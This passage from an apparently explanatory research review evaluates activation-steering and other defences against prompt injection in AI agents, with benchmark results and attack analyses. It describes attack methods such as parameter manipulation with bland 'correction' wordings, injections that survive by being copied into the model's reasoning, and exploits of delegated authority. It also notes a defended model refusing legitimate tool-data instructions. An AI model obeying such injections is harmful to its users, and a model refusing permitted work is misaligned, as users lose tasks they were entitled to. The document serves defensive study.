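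Shah and colleagues also found a steering direction, but for jailbreaks. They computed it by averaging the difference between the trained and original models' activations at the shared tokens. Adding this direction to the original Qwen3-8B made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the trained model made it comply again. Refusals of harmless requests stayed near zero up to a steering strength of 5 and reached about 21% at the highest strength. This direction controls refusal, and refusing to summarise the emails would not return the assistant to the user's task.

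*Weight-Level Defenses Improve LLM Agent Adversarial Robustness* introduces ALICE, which is closer to the agent setting. It trains on pairs of agent runs with and without an attack, and is meant to redirect the activations of generated tokens towards the user's original task when an injection is present. On AgentDojo with Llama-3.3-70B, the average success rate of 13 attacks fell from 14.04% to 0.31%. Under attack, the defended model completed 41.7% of the users' tasks, compared with 43.9% for the undefended model.

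That last figure fell slightly, though one might expect it to rise as the attacks failed if ALICE fully restored the user's task. Part of the explanation may be that undefended agents often complete both tasks, as Qwen3-30B did, so the result doesn't refute the intended mechanism. It doesn't confirm the mechanism either, because both figures measure what the agent did, not how close its activations came to those of a clean run.

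### How far back does a steered activation come?

The two-dimensional example from the section on steering vectors shows how a defence can reduce the unwanted part of an activation without bringing the whole activation back. The numbers are an illustration and don't come from any model. The attacked activation was $(3, 4)$, and CounterSteer's formula with a shift of 2 turned it into about $(1.21, 4.85)$. Suppose the same token would have had the activation $(0, 4)$ without the injection. Recovery can then be defined as the share of the distance to the clean activation that the defence removes:

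$$R = 1 - \frac{\lVert \mathbf{h}_{\text{steered}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{clean}} \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{h}_{\text{attacked}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{clean}} \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means an exact match, 0 means no progress, and a negative value means that the defence has moved the activation further away. For the shift of 2:

1. The unwanted component falls from 3 to 1.21, a reduction of about 60%.
2. The distance to the clean activation was 3 before steering.
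3. Afterwards it is $\sqrt{1.21^2 + 0.85^2} \approx 1.48$, so $R$ is about 51%.

The recovery is smaller than the reduction in the unwanted component because rescaling the activation to its original length pushes the other component from 4 up to 4.85. Larger shifts widen the gap between the two measures:

| Shift | Steered activation | Unwanted component | Distance to clean | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
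| 0 | (3, 4) | 3 | 3 | 0% |
| 2 | (1.21, 4.85) | 1.21 | 1.48 | 51% |
| 3 | (0, 5) | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| 4 | (−1.21, 4.85) | −1.21 | 1.48 | 51% |
| 6 | (−3, 4) | −3 | 3 | 0% |
| 8 | (−3.90, 3.12) | −3.90 | 4.00 | −33% |

A shift of 3 removes all of the unwanted component but recovers only 67% of the distance. A probe that measured only that component would rate the last row as the safest, although its activation is further from the clean activation than the attacked one was. Real shifts of eight or twelve standard deviations might be in either part of this table, depending on how far the injection moved the activation. Harmless tokens have no such displacement to reverse, so steering can only move their activations away from where they started. In the earlier example, it moves the harmless activation $(0, 5)$ by 1.89.

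To measure recovery in a real model, a researcher would need a clean run to compare with. The injected tokens themselves have no counterpart there, so the comparison has to use tokens that come later and appear in both runs, such as the markers between the tool result and the reply. Each user task would need four runs:

1. The emails contain a harmless sentence of the same length in place of the injection.
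2. The emails contain the injection, and there is no defence.
3. The emails contain the injection, and the defence is on.
4. The emails contain the injection, and the model gets a random push of the same size.

The researcher would then calculate $R$ for the defence and for the random push, in layers after the last edit. Swapping one harmless sentence for another also moves the activations a little, so the researcher should not expect the defended run to match the clean run more closely than that. To show a return to this user's task, the defended run would also have to be closer to the clean run for the same request than to clean runs for other requests.

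Distance alone would still not be enough, because most of it may come from dimensions that don't affect which instruction the model follows. The distances that Abdelnabi and colleagues measured with TaskTracker were similar whether or not the model obeyed the injection. The researcher could test whether the clean activations matter by copying them into the attacked run at the same tokens. If the model then returns to the summary, those activations affect which instruction it follows, and a high $R$ would be good evidence that the defence works by restoring them. If copying them doesn't affect the attack, the instruction is reaching the reply by another route, such as the cached keys and values of the injected sentence, and the measurement would have to include that route too.

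## How many attacks still succeed, and which ones?

In Russinovich's tests on AgentDojo, 1 to 14 attacks per model succeeded with CounterSteer, compared with 18 to 88 without a defence. In many of the cases where an attack still succeeded, the user had told the agent to follow the instructions in the document that carried the attack. In other tests, most of the attacks that still succeeded were parameter manipulations, where the agent makes the tool call the user asked for but uses the attacker's value in it.

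### Results on two agent benchmarks

Russinovich's fixed selection of 180 AgentDojo pairs has 49 each from banking and Slack, and 41 each from travel and the office workspace. In the table, an attack is "blocked" if it succeeded only without the defence and "introduced" if it succeeded only with it.

| Model | Successful attacks, undefended | Successful attacks, CounterSteer | Blocked | Introduced | Benign utility |
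|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 84 of 177 | 14 of 177 | 70 | 0 | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 88 of 180 | 13 of 180 | 75 | 0 | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 43 of 180 | 1 of 180 | 42 | 0 | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 40 of 180 | 10 of 180 | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 180 | 9 of 180 | 11 | 2 | 100% |

The result for Llama-3.1-8B is the least certain. In a repeat on different hardware, 11 attacks still succeeded instead of 9, and that smaller drop was not statistically significant.

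The selection gives banking and Slack more weight than the full benchmark does. On Gemma-4-31B, those two environments account for 41 of the 43 attacks that succeeded without a defence. Weighting the four environments as the full benchmark does would lower the undefended success rate from 23.9% to about 19%. The table is therefore better for comparing defended with undefended runs than for estimating how often an attack would succeed in practice.

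On gpt-oss-20b, all 14 attacks that still succeed are among the 36 cases with delegated authority, which Russinovich puts outside his threat model. He separated these cases only after seeing which attacks succeeded, although the rule he used depends only on the wording of the user's request. On Qwen3-30B, 5 of the 13 attacks that still succeed involve no delegation and are plain failures of the defence.

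AgentDyn is a harder benchmark with 60 open-ended tasks in software development, shopping and daily life. CounterSteer cut attack success on AgentDyn from 39.3% to 3.1% for gpt-oss-20b, from 48.2% to 2.1% for Qwen3-30B and from 15.6% to 6.7% for GLM-4.5-Air. It kept about 90% of benign utility for gpt-oss-20b but only 78.8% for GLM-4.5-Air, which had lost no benign utility on AgentDojo. Llama-3.1-8B solved two of the 60 tasks, too few to test a defence. Russinovich gives no AgentDyn result for Gemma-4-31B.

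### What counts as a successful attack

Russinovich uses two definitions of success in his own tests. Under the obedience-based definition, an attack succeeds if the agent performs the injected action, either by calling the attacker's tool with content from the injection or by putting the attacker's content in the targeted argument. Under the exact-payload definition, the agent must also deliver the attacker's text word for word. If an injection tells an email assistant to send a stranger a particular sentence about a contract, and the assistant sends a paraphrase, the attack succeeds only under the obedience-based definition.

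The definition of a successful attack can greatly change the result. In one search for parameter manipulations that work on undefended gpt-oss-20b, the attacker succeeded on all 18 samples under the obedience-based definition but on only 3 under the exact-payload definition. The stricter definition would have made an unprotected model look fairly safe. Under the broader one, failed attacks sometimes count as successes, as happened with a reply that quoted the injected text only to call it weird.

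AgentDojo's checkers can miss an attack if the model's output length is capped. A model that reasons at length may reach the cap before it makes the harmful call, and the checker then records a failed attack, just as if the model had ignored the injection.

Russinovich tested gpt-oss-20b with a limit of 768 tokens per turn, then repeated the test with 4,096. On the 172 cases with a result at both limits, undefended attack success rose from 36.1% to 46.5%. Almost all of the increase came from cases the shorter limit had cut off, where success rose from 15.6% to 51.1%. With CounterSteer, the overall rate rose only from 6.8% to 7.9%, so the short limit had hidden many more successful attacks on the undefended model than on the defended one.

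The main results use the longer limit, except those for GLM-4.5-Air, which use 8,192 tokens. A few gpt-oss-20b runs still ended while the model was carrying out the attack, so Russinovich treats all his agent attack rates as lower bounds. Rates measured at different limits aren't comparable, even for the same model and benchmark.

### CounterSteer compared with other defences

Russinovich ran nine other inference-time defences on the same 180 cases and compared each with its own undefended run. Three of them only change the prompt: a reminder, a sandwich that repeats the user's request after the retrieved text, and spotlighting, which puts delimiters around that text. PromptGuard-2 and a detector based on the language model DeBERTa are input filters like PIGuard. The table leaves out the mechanical tool filter because the agent could do little ordinary work with that filter on.

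| Defence | gpt-oss-20b, attack success | gpt-oss-20b, benign utility | Qwen3-30B, attack success | Qwen3-30B, benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 100% | 48.9% | 100% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 90.6% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| AGRI | 6.2% | 78.0% | 10.0% | 100% |
| CachePrune | 21.6% | 88.7% | – | – |
| PromptGuard-2 | 20.5% | 100% | 22.8% | 100% |
| DeBERTa filter | 3.4% | 47.2% | 8.9% | 54.9% |
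| PIGuard | 1.1% | 58.2% | 0.6% | 62.7% |
| Reminder | 27.3% | 88.7% | 35.6% | 96.1% |
| Sandwich | 31.6% | 88.2% | – | – |
| Spotlighting | 42.0% | 92.5% | – | – |

CounterSteer's figures for gpt-oss-20b are slightly worse here than in the first table because they come from a separate run. The attack success rate against the undefended model also varied between runs, from 41.5% to 48.9%, so differences of a few points between defences mean little.

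On gpt-oss-20b, every defence with a lower attack success rate than CounterSteer also lost more benign utility. The choice is less clear on Qwen3-30B, where AGRI let through slightly more attacks than CounterSteer but lost no benign utility. On Llama-3.1-8B, PIGuard allowed 0.6% of attacks to succeed, against 5.0% for CounterSteer, and still kept 92.3% of benign utility. Llama-3.1-8B solves so few tasks that a filter has little useful work to disrupt.

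Russinovich, who developed CounterSteer, ran the comparison and reimplemented two of the rival defences himself. Dong and colleagues had released only the probes for AGRI, so he built the rest from their description. In their tests, gpt-oss-20b kept about 95% of its benign utility with AGRI, compared with 78% with his version. The tests used different tasks and settings, but the gap is large enough that his results may understate AGRI's performance.

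CachePrune had no public code, so Russinovich tested his own version on Llama-3-8B. It reduced attack success from 51% to 1%, a larger drop than the CachePrune paper reported. However, his test used approximations of the paper's attacks and 100 questions drawn almost entirely from one article, so it shows that his version can work but not that it matches the original.

Russinovich's comparison has no valid results for ICON, ARGUS or V-Steer. ICON had no released code, and he did not run it or V-Steer. He tried to adapt ARGUS's rule for setting the steering strength, but ARGUS had been evaluated only on images, video and audio, and the attempt gave no usable measurement. The comparison therefore can't show whether an always-on vector works better than the main gated methods of steering and masking.

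### Attackers who adapt to the defence

All the results so far come from fixed attacks. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a defence can do well on such tests by recognising features of particular wordings. Their benchmark revises injections based on whether earlier attempts succeeded, without access to the model's weights or internal state. On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the revised ones.

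Russinovich ran this attacker for six rounds against his own defence and the others. Each figure is the average success rate over 36 combinations of environment, attacker's goal and injection location:

| Defence | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 73.0% | 37.7% |
| CounterSteer | 17.5% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| AGRI | 14.3% | 41.1% | – |
| CachePrune | 30.5% | 55.8% | 25.2% |
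| PromptGuard-2 | 52.7% | 67.0% | 36.9% |
| PIGuard | 16.6% | 36.0% | – |
| DeBERTa filter | 14.6% | – | – |
| SecAlign | 16.0% | – | – |
| Prompt wording | 47.3–58.5% | – | – |

CounterSteer reduced attack success to about a quarter of its undefended level on gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B, but it gave little protection on Llama-3.1-8B. PromptGuard-2, which did not reduce benign utility in the fixed tests, stopped few adapted attacks on any of the three models. AGRI's performance also depended heavily on the model. On both larger models, its probe often detected the attack and inserted the warning, but the model carried out the attack anyway.

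Adapting the attacks added little against CounterSteer. On gpt-oss-20b, the unmodified attacks succeeded 14.7% of the time, and six rounds of revision raised this to 17.5%. The successful attacks were concentrated in banking, where CounterSteer let through 45.8% of attacks. Russinovich attributes this to tasks in which the user tells the agent to pay whatever a document specifies. The attack can then be written as ordinary billing information, with no instruction for the steering vector to suppress. Ma and colleagues likewise found that attacks succeed much more often when the user lets the retrieved content determine what the agent does.

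A stronger attacker, who had the model's weights and the exact steering vector and strength, hijacked a tool in 2 of 52 cases against gpt-oss-20b with CounterSteer (4%, 95% confidence interval 1% to 13%). This suggests that the defence doesn't rely on keeping its vector secret. However, the optimised attacks were no better than plain ones against the undefended model, so a better-designed attack might succeed more often.

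Russinovich also replayed successful human-written attacks from the LLMail-Inject challenge. Of 2,052 attempts against gpt-oss-20b, 128 succeeded without CounterSteer and none succeeded with it. The baseline was low partly because people had written the attacks for other models, so the replay effectively tests the defence on only those 128. Zero successes in 128 independent attempts would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%. On Qwen3-30B, 117 of 1,537 attempts succeeded without the defence and none succeeded with it.

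Several relevant tests are missing or inconclusive:

- No adaptive attacker of any kind has faced CounterSteer on GLM-4.5-Air or Gemma-4-31B.
- AutoDojo stopped after six rounds, although Russinovich notes that attackers with larger budgets routinely break defences of this kind.
- He did not test injections optimised to have little activation along the steering direction.
- The attacks that used the model's weights were inconclusive on Qwen3-30B, and on gpt-oss-20b they said little about parameter manipulation because they aimed at responses the model doesn't normally produce.
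- He did not organise a live test in which people tried to defeat CounterSteer itself.

CounterSteer doesn't edit the model's own writing, which leaves another gap for injections that spread through it. Russinovich tried to exploit this gap on gpt-oss-20b, but the attacks rarely worked even without a defence, so the tests couldn't show whether CounterSteer stops them.

### When the attacker changes only a value

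CounterSteer stops parameter manipulation less reliably than it stops tool hijacking. A control that only checks which tool the agent calls won't catch parameter manipulation, because the agent still calls the tool the user wanted.

Russinovich measured the two kinds of attack separately because, he says, no public benchmark isolates parameter manipulation. He hid injections in web pages and in records from tool logs. The table gives attack success on held-out samples before and after CounterSteer:

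| Model | Tool hijack, web pages | Tool hijack, tool logs | Parameter manipulation, web pages | Parameter manipulation, tool logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.1% → 0% | 67.5% → 1.3% | 96.2% → 13.5% | 59.1% → 4.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.1% → 0% | 72.2% → 3.3% | 100% → 17.3% | 52.2% → 6.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 86.5% → 0% | – | 96.2% → 3.8% | – |
| GLM-4.5-Air | – | – | 80.8% → 1.9% | – |

Parameter manipulation accounts for 10 of the 11 attacks that got through on gpt-oss-20b and 13 of the 16 on Qwen3-30B. On Llama-3.1-8B, every parameter manipulation attack on web pages succeeded without a defence, and Russinovich found no usable steering strength that stopped them.

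An attacker who can try different wordings does better. On gpt-oss-20b, Russinovich tried up to 24 wordings on each of 18 development samples and counted a sample as failed if any of them worked:

| Defence | Samples that failed | Share of all attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 18 | 70.8% |
| Spotlighting | 18 of 18 | 59.5% |
| CachePrune | 17 of 18 | 60.4% |
| CounterSteer | 13 of 18 | 30.3% |
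| SecAlign | 1 of 18 | 0.2% |

CounterSteer more than halved the success rate of a single attempt, but an attacker who could search over 24 attempts still succeeded on most samples. The same kind of search for tool hijacks succeeded on only 3 of 18 samples. Bland wordings that presented the new value as a simple correction were among the most effective against CounterSteer.

To find out why, Russinovich trained linear probes to predict whether the model would adopt the attacker's value. The probes did little better than guessing on the tokens of the injected sentence (AUROC 0.527) and no better on the tokens between the injection and the start of the response (0.447 to 0.526). They did much better only at the point where the model writes the value into the tool call (0.824 to 0.903).

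These attacks may still succeed because the model copies the injected sentence into its reasoning. CounterSteer edits the original sentence but not the copy, which later tokens can attend to. In successful attacks, the model first quotes the sentence in its reasoning and later adopts the value, typically after about 1,300 characters.

The way CounterSteer builds its vector may add to the problem. If the decision to follow an injected sentence comes after that sentence, the activations on it may be almost the same whether the attack is followed or resisted. The vector would then mainly capture how authoritative the sentence sounds. Consistent with this, steering reduced the success of parameter manipulations by 65 to 79% when they claimed authority, but by only 34% when they were plainly worded.

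Russinovich had a similar problem when adapting CachePrune to gpt-oss-20b. CachePrune relies on the first token of the response, but responses that followed the attacker began with the same token as those that followed the user. They diverged only 4 to 36 tokens later, inside the model's reasoning.

These results don't rule out a trace of the decision in the retrieved text, which a non-linear probe or a probe at another position might find. Editing that text also clearly affects many of these attacks, since CounterSteer reduced their success rate from 96.2% to 13.5% for gpt-oss-20b on web pages.

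Russinovich also tried steering the generated tokens, using a direction fitted at the point where the decision becomes readable. With this addition, 4 of 65 held-out attacks succeeded, compared with 5 without it. In the search over wordings, it reduced the number of failed samples only from 13 to 11. The model may already have settled on the value in its reasoning by the time the decision becomes readable.

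### How SecAlign does better, and where it doesn't

SecAlign fine-tunes a model on pairs of responses so that it prefers the one that follows the user. Russinovich trained his own SecAlign version of gpt-oss-20b on 8,640 pairs. In the tool-log tests, none of the 91 tool hijacks or 70 parameter manipulations succeeded against it. The search over wordings recorded one failure, which Russinovich considers a scoring error, although the message the agent sent did contain the attacker's address.

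SecAlign's result shows that a model can learn to resist these attacks, so they don't succeed simply because of a limit on what the model can tell apart. But the search used wordings from the same families that SecAlign was trained on, so a fairer test would use unfamiliar wordings.

The gap between SecAlign and CounterSteer mostly disappears on agent tasks. At the older limit of 768 tokens, SecAlign let through 9 of the 180 AgentDojo attacks and CounterSteer let through 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All the attacks that succeeded involved delegated authority. Against AutoDojo, the average attack success rate was 16.0% for SecAlign and 17.5% for CounterSteer, with nearly identical results in banking. At the longer token limit, SecAlign kept 90.4% of the original model's benign utility, about the same as CounterSteer.

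Shilov and colleagues' tests of HoS showed that a more powerful attacker can also break SecAlign. CounterSteer has not been tested against that attacker, so its similar score against AutoDojo doesn't show how well it would resist that attacker.

### Checking where a value came from

A control outside the model can stop a wrong account number without knowing why the model chose it. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, describe a system that checks the origin of the values in tool calls:

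1. Once for each application, a developer lists the tools that change something, the parameters through which an attacker could do harm, and a default rule for each parameter.
2. When a task starts, a language model reads the user's request and other trusted information, but no retrieved content. It adjusts the rules for that task, for example by requiring a recipient to appear in the request or allowing one from a named person's emails.
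3. As the agent works, fixed code records the origin of everything it reads, using evidence such as the authenticated sender of an email.
4. Before a tool changes anything, fixed code checks every listed parameter and blocks the call if any value breaks its rule.

For a call to tool $f$ at step $t$, the check is

$$x_p \in \mathrm{Adm}_t\big(\pi(f,p)\big) \quad \text{for every listed parameter } p$$

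where $x_p$ is the proposed value, $\pi(f,p)$ is the rule for that parameter in this task, and $\mathrm{Adm}_t$ is the set of values the rule accepts at that step. For a rule based on origin, a value must appear whole in an accepted source. An invoice can therefore be as persuasive as the attacker likes, but if the rule accepts account numbers only from the user's saved payments, a new number in the invoice will fail the check.

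On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, ROPE reduced attack success from 49.6% to 0.3%, while the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 46.7% to 36.7%. Adaptive attacks with AutoDojo made almost no difference. Ma and colleagues reported these results themselves, and ROPE and CounterSteer were tested on different models, so the results can't be used to rank the two defences.

Ma and colleagues examined all 51 fixed attacks that succeeded against ROPE across their tests:

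- In 23 cases, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, which ROPE doesn't check.
- In 21 cases, the agent sent harmful content, such as a phishing link, to a recipient the user had chosen.
- In 7 cases, the user had left a sensitive value entirely to content that an attacker could write.

Steering could help with the first two groups, because it acts on the injected instruction before the model writes anything. ROPE could block many of the changed values that CounterSteer misses, as long as the correct value appears in a source the rule accepts. ROPE does not interpret the injected text, so bland wording does not help an attacker get past it.

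Some attacks would remain difficult for both CounterSteer and ROPE. In one ROPE test, the user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, and the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. ROPE blocked the payment even though there was no attack, because it had no trusted source for the number. If an attacker replaced that number without adding an instruction, CounterSteer would have no command to suppress, and ROPE would block the payment whether the number was real or false.

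ROPE also doesn't guarantee that the whole action is correct. An attacker might persuade the agent to choose the wrong recipient from the user's own records, and that recipient would still pass the origin check. Text the agent writes and numbers it calculates may not appear in any source, so the check can't cover them. ROPE requires the application to keep reliable records of where content came from, which many existing systems do only in part.

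Russinovich recommends combining CounterSteer with origin checks where the values in tool calls matter most, but he did not test the combination. An agent using both defences could lose some useful behaviour to each, so we can't predict how much it would retain from either paper's utility figures alone.

### Replication and production use

Parts of the comparison have independent support. Ma and colleagues tested input filters on AgentDyn with four other models. PIGuard and the DeBERTa filter again blocked attacks but greatly reduced performance on ordinary tasks, while PromptGuard-2 preserved that performance but let many attacks through.

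CounterSteer has no known independent replication. A search of preprints by name finds only Russinovich's paper, though a replication could have been published elsewhere or under another name. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences in *AutoDojo*, but these were all prompt changes, filters or system-level controls, so their study doesn't independently test activation steering either.

Russinovich has released the vectors, code, test splits and individual model responses, so others can check his scoring and repeat the experiments. Outside checks would be especially useful because AI agents wrote and ran much of the experiment code under his direction, and other agents reviewed it.

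There is also no documented production use. Russinovich, who works at Microsoft Azure, calls his final settings "deployed", but he means the configurations he tested and does not report a live service that runs them.

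## What legitimate behaviour do these interventions damage?

CounterSteer also edits harmless tool results, so it can make an agent worse at its work when nobody is attacking it. The benign utility figures given earlier, 92.9 to 100% on AgentDojo, come from only 55 or 56 user tasks per model, so one task changes a figure by almost two points. Gemma-4-31B had the lowest figure, completing four fewer tasks out of 56.

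Russinovich compares runs with an exact McNemar test. The test looks only at tasks whose result changed and asks how likely such a lopsided split would be if each change were a coin toss. Four losses and no gains give

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = 0.125$$

so a loss of seven percentage points could still be chance. It would take six losses without a gain, about 11% of the tasks, to bring $p$ below 0.05.

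Total scores can also hide changes that cancel out. GLM-4.5-Air kept 100% of its benign utility on AgentDojo, but it lost one task and gained another. On AgentDyn, gpt-oss-20b kept about 90% of its benign utility overall, but it solved only about 83% of the tasks it had solved without the defence.

The 94.4% figure for gpt-oss-20b on AgentDojo depends on the typographical adjustment mentioned earlier. AgentDojo's checkers look for exact strings, and this model often writes a narrow non-breaking space where the checker expects an ordinary one. This happens in 34 to 36% of runs without steering and 36 to 41% with it. Russinovich converts these characters before scoring, which raises benign utility from 85.2% to 94.4%. Of eight tasks that steering broke, three failed because of these spaces, and he attributes only one to suppression. A person reading the output would not notice the difference,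 but it might break software that looks up a customer's name by exact match.

### Would a lower strength or a better direction help?

The strength curve for gpt-oss-20b comes from a separate run, without the typographical adjustment:

| Strength $\alpha$ | Attack success | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5% | 100% |
| 3.0 | 31.1% | 92.2% |
| 4.12 | 24.9% | 86.3% |
| 5.5 | 14.7% | 86.3% |
| 6.7 | 10.7% | 84.3% |
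| 8.06 (deployed) | 8.5% | 82.0% |

Most of the loss in benign utility occurs at low strengths. Raising the strength from 0 to 4.12 lowers benign utility by 13.7 points. Raising it from there to the deployed strength lowers utility by only 4.3 more points and reduces the number of attacks that still succeed by two thirds. Turning the strength down to 5.5 would recover those 4.3 points but let through almost twice as many attacks.

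Qwen3-30B behaves differently, with a steep drop just above the deployed strength of 12:

| Strength $\alpha$ | Attack success | Change in benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (deployed) | 9.4% | −5.4 points | 69.4% |
| 14 | 3.3% | −19.6 points | 55.0% |
| 16 | at least 1.1% | −39.3 points | 35.6% |

At 16, the model fails Russinovich's check that it is still willing to act, and the token limit cut off some runs while the agent was carrying out the attack. The very low attack rate therefore partly reflects an agent that no longer works properly.

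To find out how much of the damage was specific to the fitted direction, he steered gpt-oss-20b along two random directions with shifts of the same size. In that older test, which used the shorter token limit, the fitted direction reduced benign utility by 14.5 points and the random ones reduced it by 21.8 and 27.3. Neither random direction differed significantly from the fitted one ($p = 0.42$ and $0.09$), so the random directions may not be worse, but the test gives no evidence that the fitted direction is unusually harmful.

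Geometry makes this plausible. Suppose a harmless token's activation has length $\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert$ and no component along the steering direction. CounterSteer's edit turns it by an angle $\theta$, where

$$\tan\theta = \frac{\alpha\sigma}{\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert}$$

This formula doesn't include the shift's direction, so any perpendicular shift of 2 turns an activation of length 5 by about 22 degrees, and a shift of 1 turns it by about 11. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to most activations, so random and fitted shifts of equal size turn the activations for ordinary text by similar amounts.

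Russinovich concludes that adjusting the strength is more promising than refining the direction. A better direction could still help indirectly, if it stopped the same attacks with a smaller shift. His evidence that a shift of the same size in another direction would do no less harm is also limited to two random directions and a refitted vector that performed about as well as the original. ARGUS's search found directions with fewer side effects, but it was for a different task and edited generated tokens.

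### Reasoning about text inside a tool result

An agent that compares hotels has to reason about text that CounterSteer has altered. Russinovich tested this on gpt-oss-20b by putting questions from three standard benchmarks inside a steered tool result. The benchmarks were MMLU, a multiple-choice test; GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems; and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions about its output, such as a required format.

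| Benchmark | Ordinary prompt, with or without the defence | Inside a tool result, no steering | Inside a tool result, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.6% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| MMLU | 81.4% | 81.0% | 70.2% |
| IFEval | 62.4% | 67.2% | 52.0% |

CounterSteer has nothing to edit in an ordinary prompt, so MMLU scores from ordinary prompts would stay the same at any steering strength, even one that made every email unintelligible to the model. Unchanged scores therefore show only that the software leaves other text alone.

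Inside a tool result, arithmetic didn't get worse, but multiple-choice accuracy fell by 10.8 points. Accuracy didn't fall when the correct answer was listed first, but it dropped by about 9 to 12 points when the answer was second, third or fourth. In some of the errors, the model compared the later options less well and favoured the first one. In roughly as many, it kept quoting the question until it ran out of tokens. Russinovich found that the model still understood the questions. An agent choosing between search results could have the same problem, because it also has to compare items on a list.

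The 15.2-point drop on IFEval follows more directly from CounterSteer's purpose, which is to make the model less likely to follow instructions in tool results. This test puts its instructions there, so the drop measures how much CounterSteer also reduces compliance with harmless instructions.

### How faithful are the summaries?

A benchmark with a fixed answer can't measure whether a summary leaves out a date or gets an amount wrong. Russinovich therefore applied the exact check of tool-call values and the GPT-5.4 judge, both described earlier, to inputs with no attack. He also used a looser version of the exact check, which excludes text the model composes itself.

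| Model and material | Exact check | Looser check | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, tool logs | 25.0% | 80% | 52.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, web pages | 75.0% | 75% | 38.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, web pages | 94.2% | 94% | 26.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B, web pages | 96.2% | 96% | 78.8% |

GLM-4.5-Air preserved either almost all or about a quarter of its outputs, depending on the measure. The exact check is too lenient on the web-page tasks because it does not cover the summary, which is the main output. It is too strict on the tool logs because many tasks involve writing a message, and any change of wording counts as a failure. Of 54 such tasks, 49 failed.

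GPT-5.4 reads the summaries but objects to harmless rewording. On 300 sample pairs, it agreed with a separate check for changes in wording 87% of the time, and the disagreements were all cases where it rejected a cosmetic change. The reruns of the undefended model mentioned earlier provide a baseline:

| Ordinary inputs rated equivalent | Undefended rerun | CounterSteer |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, web pages | 46.2% | 38.5% |
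| gpt-oss-20b, tool logs | 63.7% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, web pages | 46.2% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, tool logs | 40.0% | 33.3% |

Russinovich pools the four rows and estimates the loss from steering at about 7 to 9 points ($p = 0.012$). He treats this as a minimum because the reruns also include variation between separate runs, which the steered outputs avoid. Reading the summaries by hand confirmed that some had lost facts. The ranking reverses on the exact check, where 75% of gpt-oss-20b's web-page outputs matched with steering, compared with 71.2% for the rerun. Qwen3-30B showed the same pattern.

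The two results are compatible, since steering seems to preserve account numbers and recipients well while making composed prose less faithful. The exact check is more relevant for an agent that fills in forms. The judge's figures, though harsh, matter more for the email assistant because its output is the summary itself.

### When the suspicious sentence is part of the job

Some tasks require the model to keep a sentence that looks like an injection. A user who asks for a translation of an email wants all of it, including a line telling the reader to ignore an earlier message. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces SecFid, a benchmark that tests whether defended models keep such sentences. In one example, the user asks for every university mentioned in a text that contains an inserted question about which state Stanford is in. A model that answers "California"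 has executed the insertion. One that includes Stanford in the list has processed it as data, and one that lists only the other universities has ignored it.

An ordinary attack success rate counts ignoring the insertion as equally good as handling it without executing it. Hermon and colleagues measure security as the share of cases in which the model doesn't execute the insertion, and fidelity as the share in which it doesn't ignore it. They tested 48 combinations of model, defence and reasoning setting across 1,168 examples, and no combination scored highly on both measures. Llama-3.3-70B had 96.5% fidelity but only 47.8% security. With SecAlign, a fine-tuning defence, its security rose to 99.3% but its fidelity fell to 71.0%.

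They argue that the right balance depends on how much a hijack costs compared with a dropped passage. Their figures allow a rough calculation. Let $c_h$ be the cost of a hijack and $c_d$ the cost of a dropped passage. SecAlign reduces executions by 51.5 percentage points and increases ignored passages by 25.5, so it pays off when

$$0.515\,c_h > 0.255\,c_d$$

For the defence to be worthwhile on SecFid, a hijack would have to do only about half as much harm as a dropped passage. But SecFid counts every insertion as an attack, whereas most instructions in a real inbox are harmless. If an attacker wrote only one in 100 of those instructions, and following the others did no harm, a hijack would have to be about 50 times as harmful as a dropped passage. That may well be true when the hijack forwards a security code, but it is less likely when the hijacked model is a translator with no access to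 tools.

Hermon and colleagues did not test activation steering or attention masking, so how those defences would compare is unknown. If CounterSteer works partly by making the model overlook a sentence, as the earlier tests suggest, the model can't translate that sentence faithfully. Masks have a similar problem, and defences that delete tokens remove the passage altogether.

### Instructions the user wants the agent to follow

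With delegated authority, the user wants the agent to obey the retrieved text, for example by setting up a backup server from the steps in a manual. Nine of the user tasks in Russinovich's AgentDojo selection are of this kind, and they account for 36 of the 180 cases. These are the gpt-oss-20b results for the cases that produced a valid score:

| Cases | Successful attacks, undefended | Successful attacks, CounterSteer |
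|---|---|---|
| User delegates authority | 29 of 36 (80.6%) | 14 of 36 (38.9%) |
| User does not | 55 of 141 (39.0%) | 0 of 141 |

Delegation makes attacks about twice as likely to succeed even without the defence, because the user has told the agent to do what the document says. It also leaves CounterSteer less to remove, because the activation pattern it steers against is faint or missing. Transcripts of the attacks that still succeeded showed the agent complying because of the user's request. GLM-4.5-Air had a similar problem, with 7 of the 10 attacks that succeeded despite the defence occurring on a single task that told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely.

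CounterSteer still halved the attack success rate in the delegated cases, but it applies the same shift to the legitimate steps in the document, so the agent may carry out fewer of those too. The IFEval result is consistent with this. A trained defence can have the same problem. In two of six ordinary tasks that Russinovich's SecAlign model failed at the longer token limit, it refused to follow legitimate instructions in tool data.

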